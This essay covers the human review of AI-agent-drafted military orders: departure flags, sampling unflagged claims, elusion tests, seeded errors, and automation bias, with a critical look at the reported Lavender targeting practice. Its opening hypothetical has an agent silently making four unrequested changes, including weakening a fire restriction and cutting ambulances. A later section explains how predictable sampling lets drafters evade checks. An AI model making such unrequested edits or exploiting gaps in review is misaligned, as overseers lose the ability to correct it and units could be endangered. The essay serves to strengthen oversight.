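> Second Battalion crosses by the northern bridge at 0400 and seizes the hill east of the river. Its southern boundary is the railway. It fires across the boundary only with brigade's approval. It carries ammunition for two days and brings eight ambulances.

The commander asks for the crossing to start half an hour later, and the agent produces this:

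> At 0430, Second Battalion will cross by the northern bridge and secure the hill east of the river. Its southern boundary is the canal road. It may fire across the boundary after informing brigade. It will carry 48 hours of ammunition and bring six ambulances.

| Order in force | New draft | Kind of change | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosses | will cross | Wording | No |
| 0400 | 0430 | Timing | Yes |
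| seizes | secure | Task | Yes |
| the railway | the canal road | Boundary | Yes |
| only with brigade's approval | after informing brigade | Authority | Yes |
| two days | 48 hours | Wording | No |
| eight ambulances | six ambulances | Quantity | Yes |

The change from "seizes" to "secure" is easy to miss. In US Army usage, a unit seizes ground by taking it from the enemy and secures ground by protecting it. A battalion that followed the new draft literally might not attack the hill.

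### Silent edits and missing sentences

The commander asked for only one of these five changes. The other four are silent edits, which reviewers can find by comparing the flagged changes with the list of requests. Some may be sensible. For example, the agent might have cut the ambulances because another unit needs two of them, but an officer should confirm that. Reviewers can also compare the changes with the commander's written guidance to see where the agent has departed from it.

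The comparison also finds deletions, such as a missing restriction on fire, which a claim-by-claim check of the new draft would miss.

Software makes the comparison in seconds. If a redraft changes the meaning of 30 claims out of 600, checking those 30 at six minutes each takes three hours, instead of 60 hours for all 600. The decision flags and a two-officer session on assumptions have already used 6.8 of the ten hours for flagged claims, leaving 3.2. A larger rewrite would not fit in the remaining time, and the staff would have to rank the changes by review value. The method is least useful for a unit's first order, because the only baselines are the higher headquarters' order and the commander's guidance, which cover far fewer claims.

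A list of changes also omits the choices behind them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer looking at a compact diff, which shows what an agent has changed in a program. The tests pass, but the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. In a plan, the riskiest decision could be to keep using the northern bridge after a report of enemy artillery nearby. That decision would not be flagged as a departure because it leaves the plan's wording unchanged.

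### Errors in text that hasn't changed

Suppose the signed order gives the bridge's capacity as 70 tonnes when it is 40. Every later draft repeats the figure, so the comparison never flags it. If an agent corrected the figure, the comparison would flag the change, and a hurried reviewer might restore the error because 70 is the approved number. Repeated rounds of review may not help. Software reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) described narrowing their reading from one round to the next, and one ignored files that had no comments. A staff can reduce the problem by recording who last checked each important claim against its source, and when, so that reviewers can see which approved claims nobody has checked.

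A claim can also be true when the commander signs the order and false by the time a unit acts on it, as with the outdated target record reportedly behind the strike on the school in Minab. Software has a similar problem. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, examined 1,880 reports that an earlier dataset had treated as bugs in OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project. In 11.3 per cent of them, the bug came from something outside the project's recorded changes, such as new requirements or a change in another organisation's software. Another 29.1 per cent weren't bug reports, and excluding them raises the share with an outside cause to about 16 per cent.

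No comparable figure exists for military plans. The share could well be higher, since an enemy is trying to change the situation. One safeguard is to give time-sensitive claims an expiry time. If a photograph of the bridge is good for twelve hours, the claim based on it is flagged after that, even if its wording hasn't changed. The staff can also compare the sources behind the two drafts and flag any claim whose source has changed.

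A change in one part of the plan can also make unchanged text elsewhere wrong. If the canal road lies south of the railway, the new draft gives Second Battalion the strip between them. Third Battalion's paragraph still names the railway as its northern boundary, so both battalions now claim the strip. Second Battalion could fire there without telling anyone, because it would no longer be firing across its boundary. The reviewer would see a flag only on Second Battalion's paragraph.

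Code reviewers also face this problem. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a change can break dependent parts of a program that aren't immediately visible in the diff. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers of Chromium OS, a Google operating system, were more likely to catch vulnerabilities they could recognise from a few lines, such as a miscalculated buffer size, than those that required understanding more of the code. Security flaws are a special kind of error, but the boundary conflict is similarly hard to see because each paragraph looks fine on its own.

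Reviewers sometimes look beyond the change they are reviewing. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). In one, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer pointed out a more commonly used function in a file the agent hadn't touched. About 6.5 per cent of the comments named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the software that detected these references missed about four in ten of them. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' pull requests and people's.

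These figures describe what reviewers wrote, so they don't show how many problems outside the change went unnoticed. They do show that a review tool shouldn't confine people to the changed lines. For a plan, each flag could link to every other paragraph that mentions the same unit, place or time. An AI reviewer needs those paragraphs too. According to *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), language models given only fragments of code can miss important bugs or raise false alarms.

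### Small edits that add up

A staff may decide to ignore small changes in quantity so that reviewers don't have to check every adjustment. Suppose it flags only changes of more than 10 per cent, and the order allots 100 tonnes of fuel a day. The agent then raises the allotment by 5 per cent in each of the next ten drafts. If the staff compares each draft only with the one before, it flags none of these changes, yet the allotment ends at 163 tonnes. If it compares each draft with the original 100 tonnes, it flags the second increase, which brings the total rise to 10.25 per cent.

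The US Congress dealt with the same problem in weapons buying. The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises too far. The limit used to be 15 per cent above the current baseline, but according to a Department of Defense page, programmes could avoid reporting a breach by adopting a new baseline just before they reached it. The defence act for fiscal year 2006 added a second limit, 30 per cent above the original baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) lists further limits of 25 and 50 per cent for a critical breach, after which the department must justify the programme or end it.

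A headquarters could use a similar pair of limits, one on how far each draft departs from the order in force and one on the total change since the original order. Flagging every difference from the original in every draft would swamp the reviewers, because an operation that has run for a month will differ from its first order in hundreds of ways, most of them deliberate. If the second limit were 30 per cent above the original, the fuel allotment would be flagged at the sixth increase, when it reached 134 tonnes. This limit works only if agents can't reset the original baseline themselves.

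Changes in programme costs are easier to track than changes in plans because costs are numbers. A restriction on fire can weaken from "only with brigade's approval" to "after informing brigade" and then to "informing brigade when practicable", and these changes can't be added up as percentages. The fixed rule on words of permission should flag each step, but each change may look reasonable to a reviewer who sees only the last two versions. For tasks and authorities, reviewers should see the original wording beside the current wording.

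### Long lists of changes

Reviewers don't give equal attention to every part of a list of changes, even when the list is complete. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change spread over five files. The researchers had planted one bug in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. One bug was a condition that left out some customers entitled to a discount. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants found it, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. For the other bug, the figures were 26 of 50 and 24 of 56, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, but most didn't think the position of the bugs had affected their results.

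The effect is much weaker in everyday projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix for that file. The share was 56.7 per cent for files listed first and 61.5 per cent for those listed thirtieth. The association is very weak, and a later fix doesn't prove that a reviewer missed anything. Attention was more clearly associated with the length of the list. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by 8.7 per cent, so the odds in a 20-file change were about a fifth of those in a two-file change.

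An officer who knows the layout of an order may turn to the important parts first, so these effects probably differ in size for plans. But if software lists changes in the same sequence as the order, changes in command arrangements and annexes come near the end, however much they matter. Listing changes by review value instead takes little effort and puts the most useful checks first. Two reviewers can also work from opposite ends of the list.

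Keeping unrelated changes apart also helps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that irrelevant changes in the same pull request can hide critical ones. In a small controlled experiment reported in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), participants who reviewed pull requests that separated tasks opened more of the related code. A headquarters could similarly have agents put a new crossing time and a revised medical plan in separate fragmentary orders.

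### Management by exception

Departure flags are a form of management by exception, in which a supervisor steps in only when something unusual happens. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea to early writers on management such as Frederick Taylor. In 1911, Taylor recommended that an assistant go through a manager's reports and mark the departures from past averages or standards, both good and bad.

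Dekker and Woods tested the idea on a proposed system of air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would handle exceptions. They gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a simulated incident in which an aircraft lost radio contact and stopped reporting its altitude. The controllers couldn't agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how closely to control them. Early on, they lacked the evidence to justify restricting other flights, but waiting for more evidence would have left them less time to act. According to Dekker and Woods, an automatic alarm wouldn't have solved this because such alarms are typically set to go off too early or too late.

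The study was small and exploratory, with static displays and no time limit, so it gives no error rates for controllers, let alone for officers reading plans. A draft order, unlike an aircraft, can also wait while someone investigates. The dilemma matters more as execution approaches. A 10 per cent threshold might produce dozens of unnecessary flags two days before the crossing and miss a fatal five-minute change an hour before it.

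Their distinction between an anomaly and an exception applies to plans at any stage. An anomaly is a departure from what people expect, while an exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the situation isn't handling it well, or soon won't be. Flagging departures identifies only anomalies. Suppose the enemy has moved. If the agent changed the crossing point in response, the reviewer sees a flag on good work. If the agent left it alone, there is an exception, but the reviewer sees no flag. The reviewer therefore needs a short account of what has happened since the baseline, and should ask which paragraphs ought to have changed.

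Dekker and Woods recommend that a machine report growing difficulty in meeting its targets before it reaches a limit. A planning agent could report that it can still meet the 0400 crossing, but only by cutting the gap between battalions from 20 minutes to five. This report depends on the agent's own assessment, so supervisors still have to check for themselves. Dekker and Woods cite research which found that effective supervisors actively search for information instead of waiting for reports, and they compare this active search to a "directed telescope". A commander could do this by picking an unchanged paragraph of the plan and asking the staff what evidence from the past day shows that it still holds.

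## Sampling the claims that were not flagged

A commander who picks one unchanged paragraph and asks what still supports it is taking a sample of one. The staff with the 600-claim plan has set aside five hours to check 50 of the 500 unflagged claims. It should choose those 50 differently depending on whether it wants to estimate how many errors remain or find as many as it can.

### Estimating errors and finding them

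The staff should choose the 50 claims at random if it wants to estimate the error rate among unflagged claims, so that the sample resembles the other 450. If it wants to find errors, it should review the unflagged claims with the highest review value. These aims conflict because the error rate in a hand-picked group can't be used to estimate the rate among the other claims, while reviewers checking a random sample spend most of their time on correct claims.

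Suppose 5 of the 500 claims are wrong. A random 50 will contain half an error on average. The chance that it misses all five is

(450/500) × (449/499) × (448/498) × (447/497) × (446/496) = 0.59

so the staff has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to check 225 claims, which takes 22.5 hours. That is more than the staff has for the whole plan. Random sampling at this scale is therefore a poor way to catch a handful of errors, and its main use is as a measurement.

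### A sample with no errors in it

In this example, the sample will most likely contain no errors, which the staff could easily misread as proof that the plan has none. If a share r of the claims is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is about (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n checks that find no errors, the staff can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

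For 50 clean checks, the limit is 6 per cent, or 30 wrong claims in a list of 500. The exact limit for a list of that length is slightly lower, at 27, because the sample covers a tenth of it. A staff officer who reports "no errors found in the sample" should add that the list could still contain more than two dozen wrong claims.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have used samples like this for years. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, and there may be millions to search. Software ranks the documents, and people read those ranked highest. They then check a random sample of the rest for relevant documents they missed, which is called an elusion test. In a plan, reviewers look for wrong claims instead, and the share of the sample that is wrong is the estimated elusion rate.

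Suppose the 100 flagged claims held 20 errors, and the sample of 50 from the remainder contains one. The elusion rate is 1 in 50, or 2 per cent, which suggests about 10 errors among the 500. The share of all errors that fell in the flagged set, known as recall, is then

20 / (20 + 0.02 × 500) = 67 per cent

This figure is less certain than it looks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one error in 50 runs from about 0.05 to 10.6 per cent, so the remainder could contain anywhere from less than one error to 53. That implies recall between 27 and 99 per cent, though the error the staff has already found in the remainder lowers the upper limit to 95 per cent. A commander couldn't tell from this sample whether the flags catch nearly all the errors or only about a quarter of them.

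Larger samples give much more precise estimates. ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which 3 of 1,078 sampled documents are relevant. The elusion rate is then between 0.06 and 0.81 per cent, and recall between 83 and 99 per cent. A single plan of 600 claims can't supply a sample that large, but 50 checks on each of twenty plans would give 1,000. If those checks found 20 errors, the interval would shrink to between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. This interval would describe the average plan from these agents under these flagging rules. The plan under review could be much worse than average, and the record loses its value once somebody changes the agent or the rules.

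The test also assumes that people correctly judged everything they read, and a bigger sample from the unread pile won't fix that. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the problem with an invented collection of five million documents. An elusion sample alone suggests that the review found 76 per cent of the relevant documents. Also sampling the documents that reviewers had read, and counting their mistakes, lowers the figure to 37 per cent. The article also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample put recall at 100 per cent. A blinded expert who read a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64 per cent, because the reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant. The article's author works for a document-review company and advises plaintiffs, who gain from stricter tests, but judges in two large US cases have also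 refused to accept an elusion sample on its own.

The same thing can happen to the plan. Suppose reviewers find 20 errors in the flagged claims but miss another 10, and the unflagged claims contain 10 more. The reviewers have caught half of the 40 errors, but leaving out the 10 they missed would put the figure at two-thirds. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) multiply the rates for the two stages. If flags capture 67 per cent of errors and reviewers recognise 70 per cent of those, the process catches 47 per cent overall. They regard 70 per cent as about the most to expect of a competent legal reviewer, and the average in the studies they cite is 50 to 59 per cent. Officers may do better on many claims, because whether a bridge can carry 70 tonnes is less debatable than whether a document is relevant, but they should still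 measure how many errors they catch.

To test how thorough the first reviewers were, a second officer could recheck ten of the flagged claims they passed. The ten should be mixed with unreviewed claims, because someone who knows that a colleague has approved a claim may check it less carefully. This takes an hour. The alternative is to trust the reviewers' own sense of how thorough they were. Grossman and Cormack describe a classic test of that sense, in which Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the files on a train accident in 1985. The searchers continued until they believed they had at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but on average they had 20 per cent.

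### Sampling by risk

A staff can make better use of 50 checks by dividing the unflagged claims into strata, or groups of similar claims, and sampling some more heavily than others. Suppose the unflagged claims include 100 figures and times, of which about 8 are wrong, and 400 other claims, of which about 2 are wrong. Sampling both groups at the same rate would put 40 of the 50 checks on the group with only about 2 of the 10 errors.

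The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard solution in 1934. In a version that allows for the cost of each check, the number of checks in a stratum should be proportional to

N × √(r(1 − r)) / √q

where N is the number of claims in the stratum, r is their error rate and q is the time each check takes. The square root of r(1 − r) measures how much the claims vary, which is zero if they are all right or all wrong. In the example, with equal checking times, the two strata come out almost level at 27 and 28, so each gets about 25 checks.

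| Division of 50 checks | Figures and times | Other claims | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 10 | 40 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Neyman allocation | 25 | 25 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| All on figures and times | 50 | 0 | 4.0 | No estimate for 400 claims |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Neyman's division reduces it from 9.2 errors to 7.2, but the estimate is still very rough when the true total is 10. The staff would find the most errors by skipping the 400 other claims, but would then learn nothing about those claims.

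Unequal sampling requires a correction. Suppose the 25 figures and times include two errors and the 25 other claims include none. Dividing 2 by 50 gives a rate of 4 per cent and a total of 20 errors, which is much too high because the sample leaned towards the bad stratum. The inverse-probability correction counts each error as one divided by its claim's chance of selection:

estimated errors = sum of 1/π over the errors found

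For a figure or time, π is 25/100, so each of the two errors counts as 4 and the estimated total is 8. An error among the other claims, where π is 25/400, would count as 16 and raise the estimate to 24. Because one error found in a thinly sampled stratum can triple the estimate, the staff should report the range along with the number. *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) addresses a harder version of this problem in document search, where the selection probabilities change as the review proceeds and the estimate of what remains must stay unbiased.

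Counting errors treats a misspelled headquarters and a missing fuel convoy as equals. Auditors face the same difficulty with invoices of very different sizes, and monetary-unit sampling is their answer. They treat every dollar in the accounts as a separate item and give each the same chance, so an invoice for $10,000 is ten times as likely to come up as one for $1,000. A staff can do this with consequence weights:

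1. List the unflagged claims with their weights and keep a running total. Suppose it reaches 10,000 points.
2. Divide by the number of checks. With 50 checks, the interval is 200 points.
3. Pick a random starting point between 1 and 200, say 137.
4. Check the claims that contain points 137, 337, 537 and so on.

A claim that weighs 200 points or more is certain to be sampled, while one that weighs 10 has a 1 in 20 chance. To correct for these unequal chances, each error found in a claim below 200 points adds 200 points to the estimated loss, whatever the claim's weight. If the checks turn up no errors, the rule of three limits the loss to about 6 per cent of the total, or 600 points, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is more useful to a commander than a count of 30 wrong claims of unknown importance.

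Auditors know that this method catches entries that are too large but often misses those that are too small, and that it can never select an invoice nobody recorded. In a plan, a dangerous claim that someone has rated at 1 point has a 1 in 200 chance of being checked. The staff should therefore reserve some of the 50 checks, perhaps ten, for unflagged claims chosen at random with equal probability.

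### Learning where human checks help most

Neyman's formula needs the error rate in each stratum, which is what the staff is trying to learn. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to learn it while spending the budget. In their setting, an AI gives cheap answers to many questions, people give expensive ones, and the human answers correct the AI's average on each question. With known difficulties, the number of human answers for a question should be proportional to

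√(w × A / c)

where w is the question's importance, c is the price of one human answer (not the chance of correction, as c was earlier), and A is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's. A resembles the residual uncertainty of Tan and colleagues. If a second model's verdicts track the officers' findings in the supply annex but not in the intelligence annex, the intelligence annex needs more of the officers' time.

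Each extra answer reduces the error measure by less than the one before. If two equally important questions have A values of 4 and 1 and ten human answers each, one more answer reduces the error measure by about 0.04 on the first and 0.01 on the second, so it should go to the first. When A is unknown, the method collects three answers per question, estimates A from them, and adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as answers accumulate. Without the margin, a question whose first few answers happened to agree would look easy and might never get another answer.

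In simulations with 100 questions, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers. On a real survey, with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5 per cent. With fewer than about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to one of these lean heavily one way, the estimated variation drops and the method moves on to other questions too soon.

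Each claim is also either right or wrong, and most will be right. A staff with five strata would need 120 checks to reach 24 in each, but it has 50. The figure of 24 comes from one survey and may not apply here, but the danger is the same because three correct claims in a row would make a stratum look safe. A headquarters would probably do better to split its checks fairly evenly for the first few plans, pool the results, and only then shift checks towards the strata with the most errors.

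### When the sample finds an error

An error in the sample is evidence about the claims nobody has read, so correcting it isn't enough. The staff should decide what it will do before it draws the sample, because an officer with an order to issue at midnight will be tempted to call any error a one-off. A workable rule has three levels:

1. **Widen the sample.** If there is one error and its cause seems peculiar to that claim, correct it and check another 25 claims from the same stratum.
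2. **Review the stratum.** If a stratum has two errors, or one whose cause could have affected its neighbours, such as a misread table of march speeds, check every claim in it.
3. **Return the draft.** If errors turn up in several strata, or if one of them should have put its claim in the flagged set, send the draft back and set the flags again.

When the staff widens a sample, it has to combine the results. One error in the first 50 claims and none in the next 50 is a rate of 1 in 100. Reporting only the second batch would let the staff keep drawing batches until one had no errors. A draft sent back for correction needs a fresh sample when it returns, because the agent may have fixed only the errors it was given.

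No such rule is sensitive with only 50 checks. Suppose the staff returns any draft with two or more errors in a random sample of 50 claims from the remainder. It will return a draft with 50 errors in the remainder 97 per cent of the time, but one with 10 errors only 26 per cent of the time.

Follow-up also needs time. The first 50 checks use all five hours, and another 25 would take two and a half more. If the staff draws 40 claims instead and keeps an hour for follow-up, finding no errors gives a limit of 7.5 per cent rather than 6, which seems a reasonable trade for having time to react.

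### Seeded errors

An elusion test measures what the flags missed. An officer can also measure what the reviewers miss by planting known errors in the claims they are about to read and counting how many they catch. Suppose the reviewers catch seven of ten planted errors, along with 20 real ones. If they caught real errors at the same rate, the claims they read contained about 29 real errors (20/0.7), and they missed about nine.

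Ten seeds give only a rough figure. The interval for 7 out of 10 runs from 35 to 93 per cent, so the true number of errors could be from 21 to 58. With 35 caught out of 50, spread over five plans, the interval narrows to between 55 and 82 per cent. The seeds must also be as hard to spot as real errors. A bridge with a capacity of 7,000 tonnes is so obviously wrong that it will make the reviewers' catch rate look too high, while a plausible wrong grid reference copied from last week's order is a fairer test. Errors reviewers have already caught make good models for seeds, although they leave out the kinds that reviewers always miss.

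The seeds test the flags and the reviewers together if the officer plants them before the staff sets the flags, but only the reviewers if the officer adds them to the flagged claims afterwards.

A planted error could reach a unit, so seeds should be kept in a separate review copy that the headquarters can't transmit, with a sealed list of what was changed. The software that compares a draft with its baseline can then confirm that the outgoing order contains none of them. A missed seed causes a smaller problem, because the reviewer approved an altered figure and nobody has really checked the original. Checking the original figures after three misses takes 18 minutes.

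### Why some draws must be unpredictable

All of these formulas assume that errors don't depend on where the reviewers look. This assumption fails if the people or software that produced the draft can predict the sample. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began to model arms-control inspections. In an inspection game, one side can't inspect everything, and the other gains by breaking a rule where the first doesn't look.

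Suppose a staff section saves an hour by not verifying an agent's figure before passing it on. If a check exposes the mistake, the section spends nine hours redoing its work. With x as the chance of a check, skipping the verification gains 1 × (1 − x) hours on average and costs 9x. These are equal when x is 1 in 10. More generally, for a gain g and a penalty P, cutting corners stops paying once

x > g / (g + P)

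Checking a random 50 of 500 claims puts the section exactly at the break-even point. If the staff checks only 25 of the 400 claims in a stratum, the penalty would have to exceed 15 hours.

Now suppose the staff checks every tenth claim, starting from the first. It still checks 50, but the section can verify those and skip the other 450. The checks no longer deter the section from skipping verification, and the staff can't use a clean sample to estimate how many of the other claims are wrong. The staff can safely announce its sampling rate as long as nobody can predict which claims it will pick.

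Software agents can produce the same pattern without trying to save hours or deceive anyone. If reviewers always sample the opening paragraphs of each annex, and developers adjust an agent based on those reviews, the openings will improve but the later paragraphs may not. An enemy who learned which paragraphs are sampled could plant false reports that feed into claims nobody samples. The staff should therefore draw the sample after the draft is final, using a random-number generator that the drafting agents can't access. They should also record which claims were drawn, because tired reviewers may swap a hard claim for an easy one.

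### The Lavender reports

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), which drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the Israeli army used a sample to justify relaxing its checks on individual strikes. According to the officers, Lavender, the system mentioned earlier, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the people it had marked and found it about 90 per cent accurate in identifying links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

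The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Fortune (2024) repeated the magazine's account but relied on the same sources, so it isn't independent confirmation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

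Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, tries to reconcile the two accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?* He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He thinks it plausible that officials were describing how the process should work, while the officers were describing how people used it in the first weeks. A former military lawyer replied that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too much. The discussion below uses the officers' account as a case to reason from, without assuming that it is accurate.

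The sample was large enough to estimate the list's overall accuracy. If it had covered 400 people, the confidence interval around 90 per cent would run from about 87 to 93. But an error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 people means 3,700 were wrongly marked, and nothing in the sample identifies them. An officer deciding whether to bomb a particular house needs to know about the person inside, and the list's average accuracy is only a starting point for that decision.

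The 20-second review could hardly supply the rest, because the reported check was whether the target was a man, and every man the system had marked by mistake would have passed it. Spending longer on that check wouldn't have helped. Spending six minutes on the evidence behind each name might have, but that would take 3,700 hours for 37,000 people, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each.

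The sample's result may not have applied to later targets. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, which added police and civil defence workers to the targets. A sample taken at one threshold doesn't give the error rate at another. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, and another source complained that the people who trained the system had used that term loosely. Even a correct finding of affiliation doesn't establish that a strike is lawful or that the man is at home.

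Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that an army has to accept a margin of error because in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. Another trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. A third source said, "Mistakes were treated statistically." The second officer's argument has some force, because a grieving reviewer may well be less accurate than a machine. That is a reason to give the decision to a calmer reviewer, or to use the machine to decide whom to investigate first, but it isn't evidence about any particular man.

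Treating mistakes statistically makes sense for most of the unflagged claims. If one company gets too much fuel and another too little, a truck can move the difference, so a 2 per cent error rate may be acceptable if it gets the order out on time. But nine correct strikes don't make up for a tenth that hits a family's house by mistake. A good sample result can therefore justify leaving 450 routine claims unread, but not moving a strike out of the flagged set or shortening the check at its approval gate.

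## How flags change what reviewers notice

The sampling calculations assume that an officer checks unflagged claims as carefully as flagged ones, but flags may make this untrue. An officer who assumes an unflagged claim is safe will look less closely, and may miss an error they would have noticed in a copy without flags. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly with people searching images or watching instruments. None of the participants were reading military plans, so the experiments show how attention can fail but don't provide error rates for a military staff.

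### Cued tanks and an uncued nuclear device

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports an experiment on target cues for the US Army. Sixteen people, eight of them Army personnel, searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected onto the walls of a room. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, on which an arrow pointed to every tank and half the mines but never to a soldier. On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also appeared near a tank or a soldier, without an arrow. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else.

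The arrows helped people find cued mines much faster than uncued ones. But people found the nuclear device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, and only 53 per cent when it was near a cued tank. The device had more contrast with the background than the other targets did, so low contrast doesn't explain the misses.

Each trial ended once the participant reported one object, so an arrow that led someone to the tank could have ended the search before they looked for anything worse. Tanks and soldiers also look different, so the arrow may not account for the whole gap. A staff officer could still make a similar mistake, correcting a flagged march time and moving on without noticing that the ambulances are routed down a mined road in the next sentence.

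### Mammograms with and without prompts

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is closer to flagging. The software marks areas of a mammogram (breast X-ray) that may show cancer, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers from British screening centres 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, deliberately including many that the software had missed. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without marks.

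| Cancers | Correct decisions by readers with marks | Correct decisions by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Readers who were given marks were less than half as likely as those without them to recall a woman whose cancer was unmarked. They were also slightly better at clearing healthy women whose mammograms had no marks (94 per cent correct against 88), which suggests that the absence of marks made them more willing to decide against recall.

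The two groups were different people, and the researchers couldn't assign them at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Leaving those out raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33 and 54 per cent, and the gap between them is still large.

The readers with marks had also learned to expect better software. All of them had taken part in an earlier trial in which it missed about 30 per cent of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. In that earlier trial, with 50 readers, the marks made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. The harm appeared when the software became much less reliable than its users thought, and many of them didn't notice. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, five rated the marks as more useful than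 before. A staff could make the same mistake if its flags had worked well on several river crossings and it then used them on an unfamiliar kind of operation.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because it was unmarked. Similarly, an officer who never looks at the approach road to the bridge needs a reason to look, while one who drops doubts about the road because it wasn't flagged needs to know that nobody else has checked it.

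### Events that the aid doesn't announce

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events needing a response. Out of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, gave a wrong instruction for six and failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

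The aid still raised the total score, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. Its users gained about 11 responses on the events it announced correctly, but lost about two on the events it missed and four on its wrong instructions. Each missed event lowered the score roughly three times as much as each correct announcement raised it. If all events matter equally and the aid gives no wrong instructions, it improves the result only when it announces more than about three events for every one it misses. In the earlier elusion example, the flagged claims contained 20 errors and the remainder about 10, a ratio of two to one, which is below that threshold. Officers reading a plan may behave differently from students watching gauges, but the calculation shows how a tool that usually helps can do harm overall.

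Distrusting the aid didn't protect the students. They knew it could fail and guessed, on average, that it announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about over-reliance on automation reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Two-person crews missed these events as often as people working alone. A second officer reviewing the same flagged draft may therefore add less protection than it seems.

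### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when nothing is marked. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did, according to Kunar's summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

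Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so about 1 per cent of the cases they read were cancers. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the cases were real patients.

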